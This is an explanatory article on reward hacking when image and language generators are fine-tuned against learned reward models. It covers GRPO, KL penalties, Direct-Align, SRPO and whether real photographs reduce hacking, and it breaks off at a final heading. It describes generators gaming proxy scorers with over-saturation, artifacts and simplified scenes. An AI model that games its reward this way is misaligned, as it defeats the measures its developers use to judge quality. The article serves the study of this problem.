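# Does optimizing from real data instead of a model's own outputs reduce reward hacking?

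## Reward hacking, rollouts and the ways real data can enter training

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model trained to raise a score finds ways to raise it without improving what the score is meant to measure. It is common in the later training of text and image generators. A developer first trains the generator on a very large collection of text or pictures, then adjusts it so that its outputs get higher scores from an automatic judge. In that later stage, the model usually learns from outputs it has just produced. Some methods use outside material instead, such as a photograph for the model to alter or a human-written page for it to continue or correct. Whether this reduces reward hacking is hard to determine because these methods differ from ordinary training in several ways at once.

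### Policies, rewards and hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a reward and adjusts. The model being trained is the *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any input. A *rollout* is an output that the current policy generates during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual loop for language models. The policy receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, a *reward model* gives the whole answer one number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is a second network, trained on human judgments to predict what people will like. Nobody has a formula for a good answer or a good picture, so this number is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people want.

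Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward that a policy π collects, and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there exist policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would give 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable in this example, but such cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can act at random,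 a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically.

Almost any practical score fails that test, so the definition describes what could go wrong more than what has. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, typically the model before reward training. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behavior, and hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this definition to image generators. Experimenters often use a still looser definition, in which the proxy reward rises while true quality stays flat or falls, sometimes after an early period in which both improve. This is also called *over-optimization*.

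Reward hacking is easy to see in images. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes biases in three popular reward models. HPSv2 favors reddish tones, PickScore favors purple images and ImageReward favors overexposed regions. Such models also tend to score smooth images with little detail highly. As a baseline for their own method, Shen and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2.1 with DanceGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses the generator's own images. The average HPS score rose from 0.289 to 0.297, but the share of images that human raters judged excellent for realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3%.

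Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, saw much the same with a different generator, which produced vivid, over-saturated scenes when they trained it on HPS. They also tested the scorers directly on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with visible flaws such as duplicated limbs. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and a scorer of aesthetic quality did so in only 84.

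Part of the explanation is *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it now receives. He and colleagues point out that a learned reward is accurate only within its training distribution, and *HPSv3++* (2026) describes how the generator's outputs move away from that distribution as training goes on, until the scores lose their calibration. Real data might help because a photograph has natural color and texture, so an output built on one might stay within the range where the scores are accurate. But reward models for images have typically learned from the outputs of older generators, as Shen and colleagues note, and a real photograph may be unfamiliar to them too.

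### Where the training samples come from

Training is *on-policy* when it uses samples from the current policy, called rollouts. It is *off-policy* when the samples come from anywhere else, such as an older version of the model, another model, or a person. It is *offline* when the dataset is fixed before training starts. Training on new human essays collected every week is off-policy but not offline.

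In on-policy training, a policy that happens to produce a high-scoring exploit is rewarded for it, produces it more often in the next batch, and is rewarded again. In offline training, the policy's new outputs aren't scored, so a new exploit can't be reinforced this way, but nothing corrects what the policy would do outside the dataset either. Laidlaw and colleagues warn against confusing offline reinforcement learning's problem, which is gaps in the data, with reward hacking, which comes from a wrong reward. They leave open whether offline algorithms would prevent hacking.

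### Two directions of KL divergence

An *anchor* is anything that holds the policy near a chosen distribution. The standard anchor is a penalty for departing from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the distance from the reference model, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric. Let π be the policy and q the distribution it should stay near.

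Reverse KL: KL(π‖q) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / q(y)]

This is an average over the policy's own samples, and it punishes the policy for producing outputs that are improbable under q.

Forward KL: KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) · log[q(y) / π(y)]

This is an average over samples from q, and it punishes the policy for giving little probability to outputs that are common under q.

Suppose q draws cats half the time and dogs half the time. A policy that draws only cats has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, and an infinite forward KL. A policy that draws 45% cats, 45% dogs and 10% purple smears, which q never draws, has an infinite reverse KL and a forward KL of about 0.11. Real distributions overlap more than these, so both divergences stay finite, but the asymmetry remains. *TMPO* (2026) describes the first failure, where the policy stops producing some kinds of output, but slightly overstates it by saying that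 a policy can collapse onto one kind of output "without penalty" under reverse KL, since the penalty in this example is 0.69. The second failure, where the policy produces things q never would, deserves as much attention because a hacked output is often something the original data never contained.

Forward and reverse KL also require different information. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimizing forward KL to a dataset is equivalent to maximizing the probability of that data under the model, which requires only examples. Computing reverse KL directly requires the probability of each new output under q, which a reference model can provide but a set of photographs can't. Real data are therefore easiest to use in a forward KL penalty.

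Neither forward nor reverse KL is better in every setting. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for training a small language model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the task needed.

An anchor also doesn't correct the reward. He et al. derive the ideal policy under the reverse-KL penalty, in which the odds between any two pictures equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(score difference / β). If the reference model is equally likely to draw a natural picture and an over-saturated one, which one the policy favors depends only on their proxy scores.

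### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the image experiments use *diffusion* models or their close relatives, *flow* models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. As Lai and colleagues describe it, diffusion training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε to get xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where αₜ and σₜ set the amounts of image and noise at step t. The mixture ranges from a nearly intact picture to pure noise. The network learns to predict the noise in the mixture by reducing its squared error over many images and noise levels. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise it predicts, and repeats until a clean image remains. The early steps settle the layout, and the later ones fill in texture and color. A flow model also goes from noise to a picture, but it learns a direction of travel between the two instead of predicting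 the noise. Ordinary reward training starts from pure noise, so it uses no photographs. But the mixing formula works on any image, so the model can also start partway through, from a half-noised photograph.

### Roles for real data

Outside material can do quite different jobs in training.

| Role of the real data | What happens in training | Does the model still produce rollouts? |
|---|---|---|
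| Starting point | The procedure adds noise to a photograph, the model removes some or all of it, and the reward model scores the result | In part: the model supplies some denoising, while the photograph supplies much of the picture |
| Source to be edited | The model receives a photograph and an instruction, and generates an edited picture | Yes, a complete edited image |
| Text to be continued | The model receives the opening of a human-written text and writes what comes next | Yes, from the cut onward |
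| Text to be revised | The model receives a human draft and writes a new version | Yes, a complete revision |
| Data in a penalty term | The model earns reward on its own outputs, while a separate term keeps real examples probable | Yes, for the reward; the data term needs none |
| Preferred example in a pair | A human-made output serves as the better of two in a fixed dataset | No, in the usual offline form |

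In five of the six rows, the policy still generates an output and the reward model still scores it. Training "from real data instead of the model's own outputs" therefore only loosely describes most of these methods, because the real data changes the conditions of a rollout but doesn't replace it. The exception is the pair, which is usually used with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on better and worse outputs without a separate reward model.

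The penalty term has a precedent in OpenAI's InstructGPT. Lambert describes how InstructGPT added a term to the reward objective for the log-probability of ordinary pretraining documents, to repair losses on standard language tests. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, propose a similar term for image generators to counter reward hacking. *HPSv3++* describes this term as forward KL to an off-policy data distribution. Under that formula, the data could be photographs or images from another model.

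### Real, fixed in advance, kept close

That last point applies to every row of the table. Three properties tend to arrive together, and any of them could account for a drop in hacking: the data are real, the data are fixed in advance, or something keeps the model close to them. They come apart easily:

- A news archive that grows every day is real but not fixed.
- A stored batch of the model's own outputs from last month is fixed but not real.
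- A penalty for departing from the reference model keeps the policy close, yet involves no outside data at all.
- An editing model may receive a real photograph and, if the reward looks only at how attractive the result is, repaint the whole thing. Its data are real and nothing keeps it close.

The comparison is between two training runs with the same starting model, reward model and training budget, where one run replaces the model's own outputs with real data in one of the roles above. Real data reduces reward hacking if that run has higher true quality when both runs have reached the same proxy reward.

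A fair test changes one property at a time. The method of Shen and colleagues allows this because it starts by either generating or loading an image, then adds noise to it. An experimenter could load photographs in one run and generated pictures for the same prompts in the other, with the same noise levels and reward model, and any difference would then come from the origin of the images. Comparing half-noised photographs with generation from pure noise is a weaker design because it changes both the origin of the picture and how much of it the policy can alter. A better result might come entirely from the policy having less freedom. Comparing human-written preference pairs with on-policy training has a similar flaw, since it changes both the source of the data and whether the data is fixed.

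Three outcomes need judging. *Exploitation* is the gap between the proxy reward and a judgment not used in training, such as the human ratings of FLUX's realism. *Distribution shift* can affect the reward model, when it scores outputs unlike those it was trained on, and also the policy, when it is trained on human material but later has to work from its own. *Diversity* is how much the outputs for one prompt differ, which the reward score does not measure. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, measured it as the average perceptual distance between pairs of images and compared models at matched reward. Their method gave up to 29% more diversity than training with the usual KL penalty, with no more drift from the pretrained model.

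The matching is essential because a policy that returns every photograph almost unchanged would show very little exploitation even though it had learned almost nothing.

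## How optimizing on a model's own outputs exploits a reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training a policy on its own rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for a language model, and other researchers later adapted it to diffusion and flow models.

### One round of the loop

GRPO repeats the same few steps, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds:

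1. The policy takes a prompt and generates a group of outputs, for example 24 pictures for one caption.
2. The reward model gives each output a score rᵢ.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It changes the policy so that outputs with positive advantages become more probable and outputs with negative advantages less probable.
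5. The changed policy generates the next group.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. This saves memory, though Lambert notes that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt. Both algorithms limit the size of each update. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a version of GRPO that divides an output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, and gives no further credit for pushing this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. For image generators, He and colleagues treat each denoising step as a separate action. They score only the finished picture, so every step gets the same advantage.

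When outputs are graded against one another, a high-scoring exploit can give good outputs a negative advantage. Suppose a group contains three dull pictures that score 0 and three good ones that score 1. The dull pictures get an advantage of −1 and the good ones +1. If an exploit that scores 8 replaces one of the good pictures, its advantage is about 2.21, and the dull pictures' advantage is −0.58. The two remaining good pictures get −0.23, so the update makes them less probable even though they still score 1.

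Dividing by the standard deviation causes a smaller problem. If half the pictures in a group score 0.300 and the other half 0.301, their advantages are again −1 and +1, even if the difference is noise. He et al. found that dropping the division reduced hacking a little. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render legible text, and checked it with HPSv3, a preference scorer not used in training. The HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 for the original model to 8.11 with the division and 8.32 without it.

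Over many rounds, the policy's outputs also move away from those the reward model learned from. The limit on update size does little to stop this drift, because it compares each new policy only with the one just before it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used PPO to train language models against a fixed reward model, without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The KL divergence from that policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

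### What a KL penalty does to an exploit

With the reverse-KL penalty, training maximizes

J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. Collecting the terms gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*), with π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of π\* add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is π\*. This policy multiplies each output's reference probability by an exponential of its reward.

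The exponential can make a very rare output common. In this example a generator can produce three types of picture, and β is 1:

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull picture | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 13% |
| Good picture | 0.399 | 1 | 1.085 | 23% |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 8 | 2.981 | 64% |

The reference model produces the exploit in one of every thousand pictures, while the policy that maximizes the objective, including the penalty, produces it in nearly two of every three. If people value the exploit at 0 and agree with the other two scores, the average true reward falls from 0.40 to 0.23 while the average proxy reward rises from 0.41 to 5.34.

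If the reference model instead gives the exploit a probability of one in a million, with the difference going to the good picture, the exploit has only about 0.2% of the probability at the optimum when β = 1, but about 71% when β = 0.5. The exploit becomes more likely than the good picture when β drops below the gap in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the good picture's reference probability to the exploit's. That threshold is about 1.17 for the one-in-a-thousand exploit and 0.54 for the one-in-a-million exploit. If the exploit's reference probability is zero, it never appears at any β above zero.

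An anchor's value therefore depends on how much probability it gives the exploit and how strongly the penalty holds the model to the anchor. Real data can help with either. Over-saturated, plastic-looking pictures may be much rarer among photographs than among the reference model's outputs, but if the penalty is weak, the model can still learn to produce them. It is also hard in practice to get an exploit's probability down to zero, since generators usually give strange outputs some small probability.

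The formula describes where unlimited training would end, but a finite run can only reinforce an exploit that it samples. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained for 150 updates with 1,152 generated images per update. A one-in-a-thousand exploit would appear about once per update. A one-in-a-million exploit would have only about a 16% chance of appearing during the whole run if its probability stayed the same. However, many real exploits come in degrees. A slightly over-saturated picture may score slightly higher than a natural one, so the policy can approach the extreme version in small steps without first sampling it by chance.

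### True quality rises, then falls

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They labeled pairs of outputs with the gold model, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

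For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, which is about 7.4 times its KL divergence. Larger proxy models and more training data made the problem milder, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, yet over-optimized by about the same amount.

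Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores selects partly for noise. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any proxy gain is real, so the true reward still rises. A decline requires another kind of error, such as the kind that comes with distribution shift.

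Gao and colleagues also found over-optimization with best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs from the unchanged starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to get the same effect, but at equal proxy scores the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. So repeated updating isn't obviously more harmful per point of proxy reward. But it can move much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling, where increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 raises the KL divergence only from about 6 to about 10.

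With more human judgments, a model can be optimized further before over-optimization begins, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule in which the attainable gain in true reward grows with the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The rule closely fitted the results of tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. The permitted divergence should also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a higher limit adds no attainable reward and risks over-optimization.

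### What image generators learn to exploit

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of training Stable Diffusion 2 to raise its ImageReward score, all using the model's own pictures. ReFL scored highest, reaching 1.29 on prompts like those in training, against 0.85 for the paper's own reinforcement-learning method. But human raters placed ReFL fourth of the five, and its pictures had too much detail and a fine-grained noise.

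The same comparison hints that fixing the data in advance may help. RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on the best-scoring pictures from its latest version, broke down during training and came last with the raters. A method that instead weighted pictures from the original model by their rewards came second. Both trained on generated pictures, so the use of real photographs can't explain the gap, although the methods also differ in how they use the scores. Zhang and colleagues' method came first, but it also included ordinary denoising training on the original training images, so its success is little evidence about training on rollouts alone.

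Hong and colleagues looked more closely at which flaws follow from which reward. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, with four rewards in turn:

- HPS, which predicts human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things in the prompt.
- ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether picture and prompt match.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

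Training on a reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for whether the picture contained the right things in the right places. The HPS run's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the content and placement scores but lowered those for visual quality, and it produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle.

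All four rewards also led to the same structural faults, including warped tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier, but the pictures were still over-saturated and had these faults.

Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures suggest why combining the rewards helped only partly. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, so the combined reward's ranking of those pairs depended on HPS, whose accuracy was near chance. ORM tied in 149 pairs. Adding a reward helps when it detects flaws that the others miss, but these rewards largely missed the same ones.

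HPS training did not make every model worse. When GPT-4o graded pictures from the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, realism had risen from 0.36 to 0.45 after training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and agreement with the prompt from 0.43 to 0.42, while the aesthetic grade rose from 0.55 to 0.65. A flawed reward may improve a weak generator enough to hide the hacking, whereas a stronger generator starts with more quality to lose.

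### Delaying hacking or preventing it

A KL penalty usually appears to reduce reward hacking after a given number of steps, but it also slows the rise in reward. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty acted like stopping early, and it left a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores at a given gold score. They warned that these results could depend on their training settings.

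Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, reached a similar view with image generators. They compared pictures from runs with and without the penalty at comparable rewards and saw similar hacking, though the comparison was visual and included no measurements. Preference rewards led to recurring colors and templates, and rewards for placing the right objects led to missing or simplified backgrounds. Ye and colleagues, who add a data term to the training of image generators, also partly blame the usual penalty.

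GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the penalty selectively. For each picture in a batch, it calculates the share of the other pictures that score lower on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average of the same share under two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. A large difference means that the proxy ranks the picture much higher than the other scorers do. GARDO penalizes only the pictures with the largest differences, about 10% of the batch. It also replaces the reference model with the current policy from time to time, and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

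These are the results for the text-rendering task:

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy (proxy reward) | HPSv3 (not optimized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| GRPO with a penalty on every picture | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 |

The ordinary penalty protected quality but left the proxy reward lower, so that run doesn't show whether the penalty prevents hacking or only delays it. The run also omitted the division by the standard deviation. GARDO's run at 600 steps is more informative because its proxy reward nearly matches that of unpenalized GRPO. Both reached 0.95 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colors and arrangements, but HPSv3 fell to 6.73 without the penalty and only to 9.27 with GARDO. Without the extra weight for unusual pictures, GARDO's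 HPSv3 score was 8.61, so the selective penalty and the changing reference model account for much of the benefit but not all of it.

The changing reference model provides little of the protection. In the three-picture example, suppose training reaches the optimum at β = 1, makes that policy the new reference and reaches the optimum again. The final policy is proportional to the original reference times exp(2r), which is the optimum for β = 0.5. The probability of the one-in-a-million exploit would then rise from 0.2% to 71%. Updating the reference gives the policy more room both to improve and to hack. The protection must therefore come mostly from the selective penalty, which works because two additional scorers provide a check on the reward. He and colleagues also include those scorers among their evaluation measures, so HPSv3 is a better test of the result.

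### Better rewards with the same rollouts

GARDO's reliance on other scorers supports the objection that the reward may be at fault and the source of the samples may matter little. A perfect reward would leave nothing to exploit, whatever the source of the samples. Several experiments help test this objection because they change the reward while the policy keeps learning from its own images.

Hong and colleagues built an additional reward, ArtifactReward, from about 200 generated images with and without visible faults. It asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unintended artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. They refined the wording of the question automatically. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward, the best existing scorer. Adding it to HPS training of the larger Janus-Pro raised realism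 from 0.47 to 0.66, well above the untrained model's 0.55. The aesthetic grade fell from 0.65 to 0.58, partly because the colors became less exaggerated. A small correction to the reward removed much of the damage without any photographs. But ArtifactReward still gets about one pair in five wrong, and longer training could exploit those errors too.

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pictures is a reasonable guide to how it will behave, up to a point. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that weak reward models are easier to exploit. In their tests, CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, predicted human preferences correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 88% for the best scorer, HP. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen 7.3% and the HP score had fallen 4.4%.

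They also argue that a weighted sum of rewards can cause hacking when it sets the same target for every prompt. The highest score a picture can reach without exploiting the reward is lower for some prompts, so a model pushed past that score will exploit the reward. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt. It improved on strong baselines, but only 17% of its pictures beat the original model's on all four rewards.

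A better reward model may change the generator's outputs before reward hacking begins without preventing the hacking. *DiT-Reward* (2026) introduced a scorer built on an image generator's internal representations and compared it with HPSv3 under matched training conditions. The new scorer led to less drift toward brightness, saturation and contrast, but hacking emerged at a similar stage in both runs, with stiff, front-facing figures and invented details. Liang and colleagues found the same limit when they combined rewards. Adding HPS to GenEval restored the missing backgrounds and delayed hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate if training continued long enough.

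Ban and colleagues did the most to fix the reward. They trained a preference model on about 5 million human votes and used it to train FLUX.2-dev, again on the generator's own images. With this reward alone, the score kept rising while image quality leveled off and then declined. The best checkpoint won 50.7% of comparisons against the original model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. It followed prompts less faithfully than the original, and this worsened as training continued.

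The researchers then added checklists, or *rubrics*, for each prompt. One set of yes-or-no questions asked whether the picture contained what the user requested. Another, used only when the prompt left little room for invention, asked whether the picture was free of unwanted additions. The win rate rose to 64.2%. With a second judge, GPT-5.4, it was 56.1%, still above 50%. More preference data also helped. The same recipe achieved 53.7% with a preference model trained on 10,000 votes and 60.7% with one trained on 100,000.

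That model still had hacks. Ban and colleagues noticed two common ones among 205 failures, which were unrequested garbled text and photographic realism in pictures that should have looked like drawings. They wrote a detector for each and tried two ways of using it. Rewarding the policy for passing the detectors produced a win rate of 52.6%. Using the detectors as a veto, which cancels a picture's positive preference score but gives no bonus for passing, produced 63.5%. The veto removes the gain from a known exploit without giving the policy another score to optimize.

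Even so, the vetoed model did no better overall than the 64.2% model without detectors. It won more often on clean text and faithfulness, and less often on composition and style. Averaging the two models' weights gave 66.0%. In blind votes by users, the averaged model scored 69 points above the original FLUX.2-dev on the Arena leaderboard's rating scale. The detectors cover only failures the researchers had already seen, so a new exploit would keep earning reward until someone noticed it.

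## Optimizing a reward from noised real photographs

Researchers can stop a generator from exploiting a reward by changing the reward or by changing the pictures that the reward model scores during training. In September 2025, Shen and colleagues at Tencent released Direct-Align, a training method in which most of each scored picture comes from an existing image and only a little from the model. The existing image can be a real photograph, and Shen and colleagues tried this, but all their measurements come from runs on generated images.

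### How Direct-Align works

Direct-Align passes the reward's gradient back through the generator. The gradient shows which small change to the picture would raise the score fastest, so it carries more information than the score alone, which is what GRPO uses. The older methods ReFL and DRaFT also use gradients. ReFL runs the model from pure noise to a late step, then predicts the finished picture in one jump, which is accurate only when little noise remains. DRaFT sends the gradient through the last few steps and becomes unstable with more than about five. Both therefore train mainly the late steps, where a reward model's biases about color and texture have the most effect.

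Direct-Align can train the early steps as well, because it adds noise that it already knows:

1. Take a clean image x₀, either generated or loaded from a file.
2. Draw random noise ε and mix it in: xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε.
3. Have the model predict the noise, but use this prediction, ε_θ, to remove only a small part Δσ of the total noise σₜ.
4. Remove the rest with the known noise, which gives x̂₀ = [xₜ − Δσ·ε_θ − (σₜ − Δσ)·ε] / αₜ.
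5. Score x̂₀ and adjust the model's weights in the direction that raises the score.

Putting the formula for xₜ into the formula for x̂₀ gives

x̂₀ = x₀ + (Δσ/αₜ) · (ε − ε_θ)

The scored picture is the original image plus a scaled copy of the model's prediction error. If the mixture is 95% noise (αₜ = 0.05, σₜ = 0.95), predicting the whole picture in one step would multiply the error by 19. Direct-Align multiplies it by 0.5 with Δσ = 0.025, one of the values illustrated in the paper. Shen and colleagues could recover the coarse structure of an image even at this noise level. A quarter of the way through the denoising steps, the recovered picture was almost indistinguishable from the original.

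The policy therefore has little freedom in any single training example, but the objective contains no term for returning the original image. The gradient pushes the leftover error, ε − ε_θ, in whatever direction raises the score. When generating a picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and applies the same weights at every step (50 in these experiments), so small biases in its predictions can add up.

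The method adds noise to each image several times, at different levels, and gives less weight to rewards from the nearly clean levels. To test the effect of noise level, Shen and colleagues trained three models with PickScore as the reward and without this lower weighting. One model used only the noisiest quarter of the levels, another used only the cleanest quarter, and the third used all of them. Annotators compared the three models' pictures for 200 prompts and marked the worst as hacked if it was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. Training on the cleanest quarter led to significantly more hacking, and training on all levels still led to a considerable amount.

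### Subtracting the score for an unwanted description

Semantic relative preference optimization (SRPO) combines Direct-Align with a different reward. Scorers such as HPS convert the picture and the text into lists of numbers, f(x) and C, and multiply them together to measure how well they match. SRPO scores the same picture under two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted description in front and one with an unwanted description, and subtracts:

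r(x) = f(x)·C₁ − f(x)·C₂ = f(x)·(C₁ − C₂)

One such pair is "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". Any bias that affects the score equally under both descriptions cancels. But if a red tint adds 0.020 under the first and 0.015 under the second, an incentive of 0.005 to add the tint remains. The subtraction can also create new incentives, since the model will learn whatever the scorer associates with the wanted phrase. Shen and colleagues found that the method worked best with words common in the scorer's training data, such as "painting", while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts.

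In the full method, the two scores come from different steps. Because the noise is known, Direct-Align can move a little in either direction. It raises the score for the wanted description with a denoising step and lowers the score for the unwanted one with a step back toward noise, called *inversion*. Simply subtracting the two scores on one picture gave slightly less realism and texture but was still competitive.

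### Ratings from the runs on generated images

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward model, and generated pictures for 500 prompts. Five annotators rated the results for each prompt on a four-level scale. The percentages below are the shares rated excellent.

| Training | HPS score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
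| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Used alone, Direct-Align led to reward hacking. The HPS score rose and realism fell, much as with DanceGRPO. The source image supplied most of every picture scored, which limited how much the model could change in each training example, but this didn't prevent the hacking.

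The relative reward accounts for nearly all of SRPO's advantage, since realism rose from 5.9% to 38.9% when the relative reward replaced the ordinary one. SRPO's HPS score ended where it began, so SRPO optimized something else rather than reaching the same proxy reward with less hacking. A measure of how much better the pictures fit "Realistic photo" than "CG Render" rose from 0.463 to 0.505 under SRPO and fell to 0.414 under DanceGRPO. Under the realism guidelines, annotators also had to mark down oily surfaces, excessive saturation and overly simple textures, which are the kinds of flaw that a reward for realistic photographs should discourage. The other methods had no such target. But adding realism-related words to the original FLUX's prompts didn't match SRPO's gain on 200 prompts for photographs, so the gain doesn't come from wording alone.

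In the instructions released with their code, Shen and colleagues advise anyone rebuilding the method to switch off the inversion step first and check for reward hacking. If hacking appears, the rest of the code probably works. They therefore expect Direct-Align to hack without the penalty for the unwanted description.

### Replacing the generated images with photographs

The offline variant of SRPO replaces the generated images in step 1 with captioned real photographs. Shen and colleagues report "another significant improvement" in FLUX's realism. Their only evidence is side-by-side pictures. They give no ratings or scores, and the later version of the paper adds none. According to the code's instructions, the method needs fewer than 1,500 photographs, but the instructions include no evaluation either.

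Tencent's releases make little use of the offline variant. The published model is the online version, trained on generated images. In February 2026, the team released training code for another generator, Qwen-Image. That code uses only generated images by default, but it has an option to start on photographs and switch to generated images at a chosen step.

If the realism did improve, at least two things besides reduced hacking could explain it. The relative reward was still in use, and it had already raised realism without photographs. Training on good photographs can also make a generator's pictures more realistic without any reward. Shen and colleagues tried photographs because they had noticed that Direct-Align partly behaves like ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the images it receives. This may happen because, in the formula for x̂₀, prediction errors leave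 noise in the scored picture. A scorer that penalizes noise will therefore reward the model for predicting more accurately, which is also the goal of ordinary diffusion training. Photographs could then pull the model toward real images without a separate data term like the one Ye and colleagues add.

Shen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reward from that of imitating the photographs by training with different scorers: CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, and PickScore and HPSv2.1, which were. If imitation alone explained the results, the choice of scorer should make little difference. Comparing scorers is a reasonable way to test whether the reward contributes, but it can't show whether training on photographs made the reward harder to exploit.

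It would be more useful to run a matched comparison of photographs and generated images, using plain Direct-Align without the relative reward. If photographs protect against hacking, realism should fall less than it did on generated images when the HPS score reaches the same 0.294. Another run could fine-tune on the photographs without a reward to measure how much of the effect comes from imitation. These runs should need little compute, since the original Direct-Align run took 16 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

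### Exploits close to real images

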